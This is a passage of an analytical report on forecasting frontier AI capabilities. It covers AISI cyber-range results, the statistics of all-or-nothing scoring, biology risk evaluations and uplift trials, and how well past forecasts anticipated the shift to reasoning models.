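Outside the laboratory, results depend on changes in spending as well as changes in models. Epoch AI counted the serious software vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations recorded. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with both Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic offered partners up to $100 million in credits to search their own code. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

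Some evidence suggests that they would have. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked code library, had reportedly used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview, which then found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model was a clear advance in exploiting weaknesses, but that its advantage in finding them on a fixed budget is uncertain.

### The first completed networks

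Tasks in the narrow suite test separate skills. To see whether a model can combine them, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must work through from an initial foothold to a final objective. The first range, called The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company. It has 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it.

No model had completed the cyber range The Last Ones before April 2026. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts but failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems. AISI then received a newer checkpoint of the same model, which by May had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

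The rise from three to six completions could be chance, since each count comes from only ten attempts. Still, AISI concluded that its estimate of the frontier can change without a new model release. A forecaster who plots one point for each named model would miss such a change or misdate it.

### Why all-or-nothing scores jump

A range counts as complete only if the model gets through every step. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing all 32 steps is p^32. The average number of steps completed before a failure is p(1 − p^32)/(1 − p), which grows much more evenly than p^32 as p rises.

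| Success per step | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Runs that complete all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

Raising the success rate per step from 80% to 90% more than doubles the average number of steps completed, but an evaluator who runs ten attempts would probably see no full completions at either rate. Raising it from 95% to 98% adds eight steps to the average and increases full completions from about one run in five to one in two. A forecaster who tracked only full completions would see none for a long time and then a sudden increase, even if the success rate per step had risen steadily.

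The results on The Last Ones look much like this. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished, while the first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished three times. AISI gave both models 100 million tokens, so the budget does not explain the difference. Mythos Preview got about 40% further on average, which is a large improvement for one release but much smaller than the first completion of a range suggests.

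The formula is too simple for real networks. For averages of 16 and 22 steps, it implies completion rates of about 22% and 46%, but the models completed zero and three runs out of ten. Ten runs are too few to rule out bad luck, but steps of unequal difficulty would produce the same shortfall. One much harder step can keep completions at zero while a model improves at everything else, and completions may rise very quickly once the model can pass it. On Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview at first got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

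Counting partial progress helps only if failed runs get some way into the attack. *RangeFactory* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,148 simulated ranges, built by placing each of 287 attack chains in four network settings. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, completed 23.5% of the ranges and got through an average of 32.9% of the attack chain. The completed runs account for 23.5 points of that average, so the failed runs must have covered only about 12% of their chains on average, which means most of the difficulty came early.

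Another advantage of a large set of ranges is that they become solvable at different times, so the average completion rate can rise gradually even though each range is all or nothing. AISI had only two ranges in May 2026, too few for this smoothing, so it did not use them to estimate time horizons.

The number of attempts also affects the result. OpenAI counts one of its own ranges as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. Under that rule, a model that completes 1% of its runs has a 15% chance of solving the range, and a model that completes 10% has an 81% chance. The jump comes earlier than with single attempts but is still steep.

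### Zero Energy

AISI built harder ranges after the first two. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports results on the hardest so far, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route for the model to find.

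Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the run counts and costs for the three OpenAI models that AISI tested:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault ended a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models had a perfect success rate, so only time and cost show how the later model improved. It was almost three times as fast and cost about 60% less.

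The test conditions limit how far these results apply to real attacks. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what the public versions will do. The range had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding, so the results also do not show whether the models could avoid detection. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users, and that the models had no internet access.

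A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but in effect they started as an attacker already inside the network, so the result is weak evidence about breaking in from outside. The error matters less for the comparison with The Last Ones, where the model also starts inside the network. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

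Within those limits, the result helps show whether the models have reached a dangerous capability threshold. AISI considers it support for OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models Critical for cybersecurity. One criterion for that level is the ability to devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. A cyber range with no planted attack route tests this ability better than a time horizon does.

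The change from no successes to success in every run still exaggerates the difference between the models. Eleven successes in eleven runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 76%, at 95% confidence. Thesis9 also notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

Tests with many separate challenges show a smaller gap between the same two models. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top tier. On CyScenarioBench, a set of attack scenarios that a model must complete from start to finish, the average rose from 27% to 59%.

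GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not the strongest cyber model before Astra. Epoch AI lists CyScenarioBench scores of 29% for Mythos Preview and 37% for its successor, Mythos 5. If the benchmark stayed the same, Astra raised the top score from 37% to 59%, a smaller gain than its improvement over Sol's 27%. AISI has not yet published Zero Energy results for other companies' models, so it is unclear whether any of them would already have completed some runs.

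None of this makes the improvement an artefact of scoring, because doubling the success rate between two releases a few months apart is fast progress on any of these measures. AISI also saw the Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen in its cyber ranges before. All-or-nothing scoring can make a smooth rise in skill look like a jump, so the scores alone don't show whether skill rose smoothly or suddenly.

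The Zero Energy range took five months to design, build and secure, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote in a post quoted by Constantin. AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026 and sees no sign that the acceleration is slowing. It cannot yet quantify the acceleration because it does not know how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. For the same reason, the new result cannot extend the time-horizon series that ran out of hard tasks in May.

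## Biology: what changed with reasoning models

It is unclear whether biology had the same break as autonomy and cyber when reasoning models arrived. Developers tightened their safeguards within a year of the first reasoning models, which suggests a break, but models had already beaten experts on some written biology tests before OpenAI released o1-preview. Scores since then fit both a steady rise and a moderate speed-up.

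### Risk ratings from GPT-4o to ChatGPT agent

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) rates the model Low for biological risk, on a scale of Low, Medium, High and Critical. OpenAI raised the rating to Medium for o1-preview in September 2024 and kept it there for o1. In February 2025 it also rated deep research, a web-research agent built on an early version of o3, Medium because the agent could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. OpenAI's *Deep research system card* says several tests indicated that the company's models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, which would raise their rating to High. OpenAI expected its models to reach that level soon if current trends continued.

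Anthropic similarly wrote in its February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that there was a "substantial probability" that its next model would need the stricter safeguards it calls ASL-3 (quoted in Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*). These safeguards apply to models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such weapons. Anthropic added the safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

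| Date | Model | Developer's decision on biological risk |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | Low |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | Medium |
| February 2025 | Deep research | Medium, close to High |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Stricter safeguards, as a precaution |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treated as High, as a precaution |

Neither of the last two decisions was based on a test result showing that the model had the ability described in the threshold. Anthropic acted because it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed the safeguards. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI reasoned that a series of improvements that each looked minor could together move a model past the threshold.

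The decisions are poor data points for a capability trend because they depend on how much doubt a company will accept, as well as on test results. Both companies had predicted the change a few months ahead, but each then decided for itself when its prediction had come true.

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic still found it hard, even with better evidence, to be confident whether a model passes the threshold for help with known weapons, but it applied the safeguards anyway.

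### AISI's tests

The longest public series comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. The institute wrote more than 280 open-ended biology questions on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique, and had people with PhDs or equivalent experience answer them for comparison. It also tested whether models could diagnose failed experiments and write protocols, which are step-by-step laboratory instructions.

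| Test | Expert score | First success by a model | Best result by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended biology questions | 38% | Beat experts in early 2024 | 60% above experts |
| Troubleshooting, text only | 44% | Beat experts in mid-2024 | Almost 90% above experts |
| Writing protocols | – | First feasible protocols in late 2024 | Consistently detailed and accurate |
| Troubleshooting from images | 42% to 64% | Beat experts in mid-2025 | – |

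Models outscored the experts on the two text-based question sets before o1-preview existed, so reasoning models cannot have caused this. They could still have made scores rise faster afterwards.

The published figures don't show clearly whether models began improving faster. By a rough calculation, the rate may have stayed the same or almost doubled. In 2022 models answered roughly 23% of the open-ended questions correctly, about 40% below the experts' score. They matched the experts at 38% in early 2024 and reached about 61% in 2025. The early rate was between 8 and 14 percentage points a year, depending on when in 2022 the series starts. The later rate was 13 points a year if the best result came in October 2025, and more if it came earlier.

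AISI's method could also hide a speed-up. For some models released before 2025, AISI tested a later version but plotted the score at the original release date. This makes the older models look better than they were at launch, so AISI warns that its results may underestimate the pace of improvement.

The protocol results match the timing of reasoning models most closely, since the first feasible protocols appeared in late 2024. AISI scored protocols out of 10, then checked the feasibility of selected ones in a laboratory. A score below 5 meant that at least one essential component was missing. A cut-off like this can make steady progress look sudden, as all-or-nothing scoring can on cyber ranges.

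### The Virology Capabilities Test

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure practical knowledge that textbooks rarely cover. According to its paper *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions based on their laboratory experience. Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with images.

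For comparison, virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match the areas they said they knew best. Their score is low partly because a correct answer had to match the consensus of several specialists, and individual experts often disagreed with it.

| Model | Release | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (newer version) | October 2024 | 33.6% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 48.3% |
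| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 57.4% |

SecureBio found that o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists on matched questions. But Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist, and SecureBio concludes that reasoning models did not give AI its lead over the experts. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, also not a reasoning model, matched the median virologist.

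SecureBio's explanation is that models absorb the consensus of many specialists from papers, patents and online forums. If so, much of the early progress came from pretraining, before developers turned to large-scale reinforcement learning.

The later scores also seem to rise steadily. A straight line from the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, to that of Mythos Preview rises by 16 points a year. The score for o3 is about two points above this line, and the score for Opus 4.6 is about six below it. Extended backwards, the line reaches the experts' score of 22% in February 2024, the month Google released Gemini 1.5 Pro.

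That match is weaker evidence than it seems. SecureBio reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro beat the median virologist but doesn't say by how much. If it scored 28%, the best score rose by only about 8 points a year until October 2024, then twice as fast. That speedup would be similar to the one Epoch AI found in the ECI.

### Conflicting results at OpenAI

OpenAI's own tests compare GPT-4o with the reasoning models that followed it, and each gives a different picture.

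Deep research scored 62% on 350 multiple-choice virology questions from SecureBio, with web access and without its safety training. OpenAI reports a gain of 21 points over GPT-4o, which implies that GPT-4o scored about 41%, just above the human average of 40%. Scores then stopped rising. ChatGPT agent did no better in July 2025, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), from August, still lists o3 as the best model. A large gain followed by a plateau looks like a level shift, but the gain came partly from web access, not only from longer reasoning.

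A second set of questions covers tacit knowledge, which people normally pick up from colleagues or by trying a procedure themselves. Scores on these questions show little sign of a jump. GPT-4o scored 69% when OpenAI took its consensus answer from ten attempts, and deep research scored 68% or 72%, depending on whether it could browse. OpenAI may have scored the two models differently, and taking a consensus probably helped GPT-4o.

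On open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, models still scored below the median expert. Deep research scored 28%, against a median of 42% for 19 scientists with PhDs. OpenAI first reported a score of 43% for o3, just above the expert median, but the score fell below it after further work to remove answers that the model could have found online. A forecaster who relied on the first figure would have recorded a date for models overtaking the median expert when they had not.

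ChatGPT agent's test results hint at what agentic training and tools added. In tests that OpenAI commissioned, SecureBio found that the agent performed about as well as o3, except on tasks that required finding and combining many sources. The agent correctly answered four of ten very hard questions of that kind, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the gap would probably be smaller on a fresh set.

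### A forecast overtaken within months

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent expected this after 2030.

The institute then worked with SecureBio to measure how well such teams did, and found that o3 already matched the top team. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* dates this result to April 2025, a few months after the survey. The median forecast was therefore more than five years too late.

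This error does not show that reasoning models broke the trend. Respondents may have misjudged how fast models were improving, but they probably also misjudged how good the models already were. Even SecureBio was surprised to find that AI had passed the median virologist in early 2024. A forecaster who thinks models are far below the experts will predict too late a date even if they get the rate of progress right.

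The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI matched the top team. Experts who gave the lower figure because they thought AI was years from matching that team relied on an assumption that proved false almost immediately.

### From written answers to laboratory work

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about biological risk, where thresholds concern what people can do with a model's help. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus several AI models from mid-2025. The novices had eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks with minimal instructions.

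Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict the trial's outcome (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median prediction was that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group would complete all three core tasks. In fact, 6.6% of the internet-only group (about five people) and 5.2% of the AI group (about four) completed them. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI, but it doesn't support the large benefit that respondents expected.

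Other studies suggest that AI helps more with planning than with carrying out the work. AISI found that the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with frontier models as for people with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). It also reports that novices with a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more did better. That correlation is weaker evidence that the model helped, because the most persistent people may have used it more and done better anyway.

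In a test reported in the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic gave PhD biologists without weapons expertise up to 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult, published virology procedure. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the work. Groups using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a protocol without critical failures, and Anthropic's threshold for a notable result was an average below 1.8.

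As with cyber ranges, the rate of flawless protocols would lag far behind the average score. If the 18 points were equally hard and independent, a model averaging 4.3 failures would have a 0.7% chance of producing a flawless protocol. Even at Anthropic's mark of 1.8 failures, the chance would be only 15%.

The trial cannot show what happened in 2024, because every model in it is a reasoning model. It also shows no clear trend over the period it covers. The Opus 4.6 group did worse than the earlier Opus 4.5 group, but each group had only 10 people, and the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three.

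### Why a break is harder to establish

Biology has no equivalent of the time horizon, which puts models from 2019 and 2026 on the same scale. Experts averaged 22% on the VCT and 40% on OpenAI's set of virology questions, even though SecureBio supplied both. A score of 45% would be 23 points above the expert average on the VCT but only 5 points above it on OpenAI's set.

The VCT has also changed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the VCT's full size as 279 questions and reports Beam's score on only the 107 that need no image. A forecaster who put Beam's score on the same chart as o3's would be comparing different tests.

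Many tests stop being useful soon after models reach expert level. AISI's text-only troubleshooting scores are already at about 84%, which leaves little room to show faster progress. Anthropic left out tests that Claude Opus 4.5 had already saturated. The *Beam Model Technical Report* puts the five leading models within one percentage point of each other on SecureBio's test of human-pathogen knowledge, where a score of 31% beats the median expert.

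Outsiders often cannot judge what the remaining tests measure. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* points out that developers reveal little about many of them, perhaps to avoid spreading dangerous information. It adds that the tests arguably miss the physical obstacles that make sceptics doubt AI could enable a biological weapon.

A program cannot check whether someone handled cells correctly, so reinforcement learning improves help with lab work only indirectly. Measuring that help takes trials like Active Site's, which needed 153 people and eight weeks for a single comparison. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* announced plans for similar studies with novices. To detect a break, researchers would have to repeat such a trial under the same conditions with models from before and after the shift to reasoning models.

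### Coincidence or cause

Biology scores may have risen steadily and passed those of experts at about the time reasoning models arrived. The timing supports this explanation for written knowledge and troubleshooting, where models overtook experts in the first half of 2024, before reasoning models arrived. It also fits SecureBio's explanation that models learned the experts' consensus from text.

The date when models overtake experts on a test depends as much on the experts' scores as on the models'. If the experts had scored 48% instead of 38% on AISI's biology questions, and models had improved by 13 points a year, models would have overtaken them about nine months later, in autumn 2024. It would then have looked as if o1-preview was the cause, even though the models were the same.

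However, a steady rise explains some results less well than others. OpenAI's virology scores jumped between GPT-4o and deep research, and agents with web access could answer questions that o3 could not. Models have also improved quickly in the part of biology that is easy to check by computer. Anthropic gave models a problem in predicting and designing the function of RNA sequences, which a program can score. Mythos Preview outperformed three-quarters of the human specialists who had tried it, while Claude Opus 4.5, released less than five months earlier, did notably worse. Reasoning and agentic training may therefore have sped up progress on the computational side of biology while adding little to novices' success in the lab.

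Coincidence better explains why models passed the experts when they did, but models may still have improved faster afterwards. On written tests, the evidence is consistent with anything from no change in pace to roughly a doubling. No trend has been established for practical help to novices, because the only randomised laboratory result covers models from a single summer. Forecasters therefore have no good basis for applying the ECI's rough doubling of pace to biological risk, or for assuming that the old rate still holds.

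## Could forecasters have seen the change coming?

To allow for the 2024 training shift in advance, a forecaster needed to know whether a new method would work, when it would arrive, and how much it would add on a given measure. In the formula for a break, τ is the arrival date, δ is the size of a one-off jump, and γ is the size of a change in slope. A forecaster who was certain that a better method was coming but didn't know these values could still have been years off in predicting when a threshold would be crossed.

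Before September 2024, forecasters had good public evidence that some method would work and rough evidence about the size of its first effect. They had very little evidence about when developers would have it, or how fast it would improve after that.

### Methods that researchers had already published

OpenAI's o1-preview drew on ideas that were several years old. Game-playing programs had long used search, trying out many possible moves before choosing one. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured the tradeoff between training and search in the board game Hex. A program with ten times as much training could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the computing during play. More computing during play could also make up for less training.

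Researchers had begun to try similar things with language models. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed these methods nine months before o1-preview. In one, a model wrote 100 solutions to a mathematics problem, and a second model, the verifier, picked the one it rated most likely to be right. OpenAI researchers then improved the verifier by training it on human judgements of every step of a solution, not only on the final answer. In another method, closely related to reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a model wrote programming puzzles and solutions, a computer ran the solutions, and the model trained on those that worked.

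The objection is that this list leaves out the ideas that failed. In 2023 many people expected a lot from scaffolds that turned GPT-4 into an autonomous agent. In one early test that Davidson and colleagues describe, such agents could search a file system for a password, but none could complete harder tasks such as creating a Bitcoin wallet. Even successful projects included ideas that didn't help. Google DeepMind added six techniques one after another to a small version of AlphaCode, its programming model. The share of problems solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, but three of the six additions slightly lowered it.

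Some of the best-known ideas also turned out to be unnecessary. When DeepSeek built R1, it tried step-by-step checking and a tree search like those in game-playing programs, and reported that neither worked well at scale. Rewarding correct final answers was enough. Someone predicting in 2023 which method would succeed could easily have chosen the wrong one. Predicting that some method would turn extra inference compute into better answers was much safer, because several already partly worked.

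### How large a gain to expect

Davidson and colleagues also tried to measure the gain from each such method as the increase in training compute that would have had the same effect. If a model trained with compute C and using the method matches an ordinary model trained with compute C′, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. For example, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier beat a 175-billion-parameter model. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 26.

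| Method | Equivalent increase in training compute | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | More than 9 times, on many benchmarks | About 10 times the inference compute |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | More than 26 times, in mathematics | About 200 times the inference compute |
| Verifier trained on each step | About 8 times more, in mathematics | Thousands of hours of human labelling |
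| Training on the model's own checked solutions | More than 22 times, in programming | About 0.04% of the original training compute |

Most of the methods in the review improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. These estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the published results they used may show each method at its best. In some comparisons the larger model was poorly trained for its size, which exaggerates the method's gain. The estimated gain from chain-of-thought prompting was much lower in a different family of models. Davidson and colleagues also suspected that gains shrink when several methods are used on the same task, but they had too little data to estimate by how much.

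A forecaster could still have converted these figures into months of progress. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a fivefold gain equals about eight months of progress and a twentyfold gain about 16 months. The jump that Epoch AI later found when reasoning models arrived equaled about nine months of progress at the old rate, which is within this range. The match is partly luck, since most of the methods in the review helped only with particular kinds of task.

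The review gave no such guide to the change in slope, which within two years mattered far more than the jump. Davidson and colleagues expected further improvements, because models could learn to use more tools and researchers could find better ways to generate training data. But they left the rate of improvement over time as a question for future research. They advised developers to leave a safety buffer by starting protective measures at a lower level of skill than the developers considered dangerous, since new methods could raise a model's abilities after testing.

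Leopold Aschenbrenner made a bolder forecast in June 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay about the future of AI. He argued that simple limitations were holding models back, and called removing them "unhobbling". Models could make good use of only a few hundred tokens of thinking, which he compared to a few minutes of human work. If they could use millions, they could work on a problem for the equivalent of months. He thought a fairly small amount of reinforcement learning might teach them the planning and error correction they lacked.

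Aschenbrenner estimated from the board-game results that ten thousand times as much thinking might help as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute, which he compared to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. At tenfold growth a year, that is three years of progress. By June 2026 the ECI was about 18 points above its old line, which is also three years of progress at the old rate. His estimate is the best public forecast of the shift's size, but it was conditional on developers getting models to think for longer. The only date he gave was for agents that could replace remote workers, which he expected by around 2027.

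### Why the date was hard to know

Developers could easily afford to try these ideas. Davidson and colleagues found that the extra training usually cost less than 1% of the original training run. They cite an estimate of about $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4, so 1% would have been about $500,000. Developers also had more reason to try these ideas as the returns from larger pretraining runs seemed to shrink.

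But forecasters could not have predicted the date from money and motive alone. OpenAI published its work on step-by-step verification in May 2023 and released o1-preview 16 months later. A forecaster who was convinced in mid-2023 and expected results within six months would have been wrong about the timing, and might then have abandoned a correct idea.

The best evidence about timing was inside the companies. Reuters reported in July 2024 that OpenAI was working on a reasoning project called Strawberry, but it could not say how well the method worked. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI until that spring, so his success is weak evidence of what outsiders could have worked out. Secrecy also often keeps the people with the most useful information from using it in public forecasts. In a comment on Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), one participant in two forecasting competitions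 explains that he skipped a question about a benchmark because he knew GPT-4's result months before the public did.

Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, say it is "near impossible" to predict the effects of "true" paradigm shifts in AI, meaning completely new architectures or ways of training. They class longer reasoning as an evolution of the current approach, along with other improvements that many researchers are already pursuing. By that classification, the 2024 shift was one of the more predictable ones. But they drew the line in 2026, when researchers already knew that longer reasoning worked with ordinary language models. In 2023 it was much harder to tell whether models could learn to reason well with a little more training or needed a new design.

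### The 2021 mathematics contest

Forecasters had already run into a smaller version of the problem. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI models would reach on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition math problems on which models then scored about 7%. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for 30 June 2022. The actual score was 50.3%, close to what they had expected for 2025.

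The new record came from Minerva, a model Google had trained further on scientific papers, using a new cleaning process that kept the mathematical notation intact. Minerva wrote out its solutions step by step, a technique researchers described only after the forecasts were made. It also attempted each problem many times and submitted the most common answer. With a single attempt per problem, it scored 33.6% according to Google's paper, which was still far above the forecast.

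Google released the result on the day the forecasts fell due, which was partly an accident. If it had done so one day later, the best score on the due date would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too optimistic. When a new method multiplies the best score by seven, even a good forecast of the underlying trend is almost useless near the method's release date.

Steinhardt then made his own forecast for June 2023. He looked at the overall trend and also listed specific improvements that researchers might make, estimating how many points each would add. The actual score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, so his median was only slightly too high. Most of the improvements he had listed happened, although he forgot that larger models would also train on more data. General forecasters on Hypermind, the platform he had used for the original contest,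 again predicted a range that was far too low for MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

Steinhardt had an easier question than the forecasters of 2021 because step-by-step solutions and voting were public by then, and he could estimate what would happen when developers applied them to stronger models. His success is evidence that people can judge the size of an improvement once someone has demonstrated the method, but it does not show that they could have done so a year earlier. By the start of 2025, the best score had reached 94.8%, according to the resolution of Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus.

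### A trend forecast from February 2025

Pimpale and colleagues published their forecasts five months after o1-preview, so they already knew that reasoning models worked. They still had to judge how much the new training would add. They chose not to model it, so their forecasts are a useful record of what the older trend implied.

Their method has two steps. First, they fitted a straight line to the ratings of the best models over time:

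Elo = c × (release date) + d

An Elo rating, a system that comes from chess, measures how often one competitor beats another. Here it came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. A lead of 100 points means that people prefer the stronger model about 64% of the time. Pimpale and colleagues then used a logistic curve to turn a rating into a benchmark score:

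score = σ(e × Elo + f)

The analyst estimates c, d, e and f from past results. Splitting the forecast this way lets the analyst use many models to estimate general progress, even if few of them have been tested on the benchmark in question. The ratings also keep rising after models have reached top scores on individual tests.

A training shift can disrupt either step. Ratings may start to rise faster, which changes c, or models with the same rating may become better at agentic work, which changes e and f. The second is a real possibility with reasoning models, because reinforcement learning on checkable tasks improved programming and mathematics much more than it improved how much people liked a model's ordinary answers. A forecaster could then predict future ratings perfectly and still underestimate the benchmark scores.

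The researchers ran a backtest on 38 models using six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and the Elo version had a typical error of 0.095 for the best models. The general capability score did slightly better, but it required results on many benchmarks, while almost all leading models had an Elo rating.

This backtest gave little evidence about how accurate the later forecasts would be. Some of its test periods lasted only two months, while the forecasts were for January 2026, 11 months away. None of the six benchmarks tested agents. Most of the 38 models came from the era of pretraining, so the test could only show how well the method worked during that era.

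Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and on Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. They used a simple scaffold with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and limited each run to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The weak-elicitation forecast used only these results, while the strong-elicitation forecast also used the best scores on public leaderboards. For RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research on which a score of 1 matches the human experts, they used scores from METR and made only a weak-elicitation forecast.

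### Where the forecasts were too low and too high

The actual scores at the end of 2025 come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026, weak elicitation | Forecast, strong elicitation | Best score by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1.13 |

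The best public scores are closest to the forecasts for strong elicitation. Compared with those scores, the forecast for SWE-bench Verified was six points too high and the one for Cybench was 16 points too low. By a rough calculation from the forecast curves, progress on SWE-bench Verified was three or four months behind the forecast, and progress on Cybench was about six months ahead of it. Models passed the expert level on RE-Bench about a year before the expected date of December 2026. However, their score of 1.13 covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks and may reflect better elicitation than METR's.

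The overestimate on SWE-bench Verified is weak evidence that progress was slower than the old trend. Epoch AI found that all the models it had run could together solve only 87% of the problems, the same as the forecast score. Between 5% and 10% of the problems probably contain errors. Pimpale and colleagues assumed that scores could rise to 100%, so their curve could go higher than models' actual scores could.

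The forecast for weak elicitation on the same benchmark was much too low. The benchmark has a separate leaderboard for mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold that offers little more than a command line. The best models on it reached about 74% by the end of 2025, 20 points above the forecast. This comparison is approximate because the two scaffolds allow runs of different lengths, but it suggests that the gap between simple and elaborate scaffolds was about seven points instead of the expected 33. Agentic training is a likely reason, because it teaches a model to plan, test and retry without a scaffold to arrange these steps.

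The miss on Cybench matters most for dangerous capabilities. Pimpale and colleagues expected a model with strong elicitation to score 90% around December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had scored 100% on a subset of 35 tasks. Even if the model had failed the other five, it would still have scored 87.5% overall. The forecast was therefore about eight months late, and the result came at the start of the interval.

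Reasoning models may explain only part of the forecasting error. Few people had tried hard to get good results on Cybench before 2025, so the strong-elicitation forecast was only 11 points above the weak one. Part of the later gain probably came from evaluators and developers taking the benchmark more seriously. Forecasters who rely on leaderboard scores assume that past effort is a good guide to future effort.

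Pimpale and colleagues had warned that reasoning models might outpace even the forecasts for strong elicitation. But their date ranges extended further towards late dates than early ones. On RE-Bench the 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which included the result but was too wide to be much help in planning safeguards. A reader who relied only on the ranges would have prepared for later dates, even though the text gave a reason to expect earlier ones.

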